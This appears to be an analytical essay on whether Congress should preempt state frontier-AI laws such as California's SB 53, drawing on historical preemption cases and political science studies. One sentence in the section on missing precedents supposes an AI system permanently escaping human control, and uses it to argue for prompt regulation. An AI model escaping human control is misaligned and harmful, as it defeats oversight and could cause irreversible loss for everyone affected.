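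No state has a special position in AI law, but Congress could create one. For example, it could preempt state rules on model development everywhere except California and let other states copy California's rules. Developers would then face two sets of rules, and a federal regulator could watch how the stricter set worked. But if California's authority depended on a waiver, a hostile administration could attack it in the same ways the waivers for cars have been attacked.

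### Congress's reasons for preempting

Fu and Phillips-Robins find three usual reasons Congress preempts state law on a new technology: to keep differing rules from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one outlier state from setting the rules for everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise. They use "sweet spot" to mean the time after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before state regulation is deeply entrenched.

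Their observation that Congress rarely preempts state laws without a replacement holds in every row of the first table. Their timing rule fits cars and refrigerants, but not spam or privacy. There were already 38 state spam laws when Congress acted, which is late by any reading, and the 2022 privacy bill failed even though privacy seemed to be at the right stage.

In their view, an outlier state's rule justifies preemption only if it is substantively flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In September 2025, they thought no state AI law met this test. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination came closest, but no other state had copied it, and Colorado has since repealed it. SB 53 may well become a national standard, but its critics would have trouble showing that its requirement to publish a safety framework is a serious mistake.

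The third reason, federal expertise, applies more strongly to frontier AI than to anything in the tables. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest in model development, because it is a national market and federal agencies can more easily hire people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

### What statistical studies add

In *Policy Attention in State and Nation*, Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner (2008) looked for state influence on Congress by comparing the number of bills in state legislatures with the number of congressional hearings in 12 policy areas during the late 1990s. They found little evidence that changes in the states' agendas affected the national agenda. Their earlier work had found that Congress influenced the states.

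This is a weak test of the state-first strategy. The fullest version of the model had 36 observations and covered effects within about a year, while the median wait in the table is six years. A state policy can also become federal policy without any general shift in attention. The same paper cites research finding that the federal government later adopted nearly 60% of the welfare experiments that states ran between 1978 and 1996.

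Evidence from votes in Congress is more encouraging. Brunell and Cease (2019), in *How Do State-Level Environmental Policies Impact the Voting Behavior of National Legislators?*, studied votes on the 2009 carbon market bill and a proposed national requirement for renewable electricity. House members of both parties were much more likely to vote yes if their home state already had such a policy, even after controls for ideology and constituents' preferences. Some of this may reflect differences between states that the controls missed. If the effect is real and extends to AI, it would apply to the 95 House members from California, New York and Illinois, or 22% of the chamber, but to only six senators in the Senate, where a bill needs 60 votes.

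State influence may not last through the whole legislative process. *Vertical Diffusion and the Shifting Politics of Electronic Commerce* (2016) examined the long fight over sales tax on online purchases, in which states took increasingly aggressive steps to make Congress act. Early on, state policies shaped the options Congress considered and the arguments members used, but the effect faded as the debate went on. Something similar happened with the June AI draft, which took much of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 and then stalled over preemption.

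State laws could even make federal action less likely. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) examined whether city smoking bans build support for a state law (a "snowball") or relieve the demand for one (a "pressure valve"). Breach notification looks like a pressure valve at the national level, since state laws now cover everyone and few people campaign for a federal one. For frontier AI, the danger is that three modest disclosure laws persuade members of Congress that the problem has already been dealt with.

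### How the likely causes apply to AI

When it is expensive to keep separate versions of a product, one state's rule can reach the whole country, but companies also have more to lose from it. Carmakers could accept California's rule for cars and bargained for uniformity, while email marketers could not accept its rule for email and went to Congress to remove it. A state law that blocked the release of unsafe models would be closer to the email case than SB 53 is, at least if a developer could not keep the model out of that state. Developers would have strong reasons to seek a federal override of such a law.

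Industry support is therefore a poor guide unless it is clear what the companies object to. Congress can satisfy companies that object to inconsistent state rules by passing a strict uniform rule, but uniformity will not be enough for those that object to the rule itself. AI companies are divided on this. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits, while Microsoft and Meta made the 2025 moratorium a priority.

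All eight federal actions included a federal replacement, so the existence of one reveals little about its quality. A replacement can also disappear while the preemption remains. Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026) predicts that states will try to fill the gap EPA has left in greenhouse gas policy. For new cars, the 1967 preemption clause is an obstacle. An AI law could avoid this problem by restoring state powers if the federal rules lapse or the regulator stops enforcing them.

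The clearest difference between the strong rules that lasted and the one that did not is whether Congress wrote the numbers into law. Congress put the 90% cut in car exhaust into statute in 1970, and it did the same with the first appliance standards, the 85% cut in refrigerants and the age of 21. All four have largely survived. Congress never set a greenhouse gas limit for cars in law, and EPA repealed the limits it had set itself. The weak spam and labeling laws have also lasted because they are in statute.

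The AI bills before Congress in December 2026 mostly leave technical standards to a new regulator, so they resemble the greenhouse gas program. This is reasonable because a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations may mean little in a few years. Congress could instead write duties into the statute, such as a yearly independent audit and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and forbid the regulator to relax them. That would adapt the anti-backsliding rule for appliances to a technology whose measurements keep changing.

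State AI laws have a protection that California's car rules lack, because they need no federal permission. In discussing state limits on power plants, Legal Planet's *The Legal Barricades Protecting State Climate Policy* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court requires "exceedingly clear language" before it will read a statute as significantly changing the balance between federal and state power.

Powerful defenders in Congress have helped some states. California's delegation won the 1967 exception, and Nancy Pelosi kept the 2022 privacy bill from a vote. Vermont's three members could not save its labeling rule, but California's much larger delegation did not save its email rule either, and a Californian, Jay Obernolte, helped write the draft that would have preempted SB 53. California's representatives have both AI companies and voters worried about AI among their constituents. Smith (2026),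 in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### Where AI has no close precedent

Only five to eight companies are large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties, which is usually an advantage for a regulator. Adelman (2014), in *Environmental Federalism When Numbers Matter More than Size*, argues that clean air law worked best where direct federal rules covered sources that were relatively easy to control, and worst where it depended on changing the public's behavior. In 1973, for example, a court order led EPA to propose cutting gasoline use in Los Angeles by 82% in the smoggiest months. The public reacted with disbelief, and Congress postponed the deadlines behind the plan.

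Having few developers also removes a reason for Congress to share power with the states. In *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, Dwyer explains that Congress rarely preempts state environmental policy explicitly, because it needs the states' staff and technical resources and has to fit rules to local conditions. A federal office could oversee a handful of AI developers without the states' help, and a dangerous model is equally dangerous in every state.

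None of the cases in the tables depended on national security concerns. The nearest comparison is nuclear power, which Fu and Phillips-Robins use as an example of federal expertise. Congress put a federal agency in charge of it after the Second World War and created a new regulator after accidents in Idaho and Michigan in the 1960s. That regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, much as the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Nuclear power suggests that security concerns can lead to strict federal control, but it is not an example of a state law becoming national law.

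Speed is another difference. Six years from the signing of SB 53 would be September 2031, and developers will have replaced today's models many times by then. The wait could also be longer, because the six-year estimate comes only from cases where the federal government eventually acted.

The possibility of irreversible harm weakens the precedents most. Smog, smoking and inefficient refrigerators did damage every year, and a late rule could still prevent the next year's damage. California could get its electric car mandate wrong in 1990 and try again, but that would be impossible if an AI system permanently escaped human control. This risk strengthens the argument for using whichever legislature can act soonest. It also makes gaps in coverage more serious, since one careless developer could cause such a loss of control. And it makes waiting for an accident before passing a federal law unacceptable,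 though Congress has often done so with dangerous technologies.

### The case for early federal preemption

Supporters of preemption object that one state's voters should not decide for the country. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* quotes President Trump's warning that without a federal standard "the most restrictive state will be the one that rules". R Street also worries about small companies, citing an estimate that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, when a typical startup has a monthly budget of about $55,000. One such change would take about 11% of that budget, and several states could each require one.

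The cost argument is sound for AI laws that cover every business, such as California's proposed rules on automated decisions, but not for the frontier laws. Before SB 53 passed, R Street complained that nobody could tell which developers would count as large. The final law defines large developers by a revenue threshold that exempts startups. The argument about voters is stronger, since people in Ohio have no say in California's laws. But they are represented in Congress, which can replace SB 53 whenever it agrees on something better.

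Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors lighter regulation, disputes the idea that states are laboratories. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Reason in *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*. This is the best argument for preemption. When only New York required fire-safe cigarettes, researchers could buy packs in Massachusetts and compare them with New York's. If every developer trains its models to satisfy California, researchers have no unaffected state for comparison and learn little about whether the rule worked.

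However, a state's decision to leave developers alone affects its neighbors just as a strict law does. A model that helps someone attack a power grid can harm people in states that never had a chance to regulate it. Chilson's argument therefore supports a national rule, strict or lenient, but not preemption without one. R Street also wants Congress to set baseline safety standards.

Other critics in the Reason article fear losing ground to China. That concern is weak against laws that mostly require what the leading developers already did, though it would be stronger against a power to block releases. Preemption may also fail to bring the speed some companies want from it, because a single national regulator can delay every company at once. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics accuse both the nuclear regulator and the FDA of slowing innovation far more than safety requires.

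### The case for continued state action

The simplest argument for the states is that their laws are the ones in force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary" and says the binding rules come from state law and sector-specific federal law. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the December 2025 order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

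Governor Newsom defended the states' role even while vetoing SB 1047, writing in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing (quoted in Kohler, *Technology Federalism*, 2025). The expert group he then appointed wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that state initiatives were having "national ripple effects".

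A stronger argument is that preemption provisions can outlast the problems they were written for. *Obsolescent Preemption* examines old provisions that courts now apply to problems legislators did not have in mind, and faults courts for reading them too broadly. Its examples include the ruling against Berkeley's gas ban and a similar ban in Brookline, Massachusetts, that was blocked by state building safety laws. A clause that Congress writes for today's AI models could block state responses to future systems. Temporary preemption, such as the three years in the June draft, limits this risk, though AI can change a lot in that time.

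The strongest counterargument is that states that insist on keeping all their powers over AI could block a good federal law, as California's opposition to the 2022 privacy bill may have done. The comparison is imperfect because safer training is harder to confine to one state than privacy rights are. But Ohio could not enforce California's SB 53 or inspect the confidential risk summaries that developers send to California.

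Hung proposes sharing authority through federal baselines, waivers and joint rulemaking. The history of the car waivers suggests that baselines are preferable, because they let states set stricter rules without repeatedly asking for federal permission, as they must with waivers.

### How much thirteen cases can support

People arguing about AI discuss these cases because they are famous, partly for dramatic events in Congress. Many state laws stay within one state for decades and never enter the debate. *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority*, an inventory from the early 1990s by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, would be a better starting point for a fair sample. Nobody has yet checked the patterns in the tables against such a list.

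There are also very few cases. Three of the eight federal rules were weaker than those they displaced. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 76%. The cases are not independent either, because two concern cars, four concern tobacco, and California led in at least half of them, often with the same agencies and politicians involved. The pattern about rules that help customers refuse rests on three cases and has a known exception.

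Calling a federal rule "weaker" requires judgment too. The 2016 federal food label was weaker than Vermont's but stronger than the voluntary one the House had passed a year earlier. Whether Vermont's law succeeded depends on which of those two the federal label is compared with, and on what Congress would have done if Vermont had never acted. What Congress would have done can't be determined from the historical record, for Vermont or for the other lead states.
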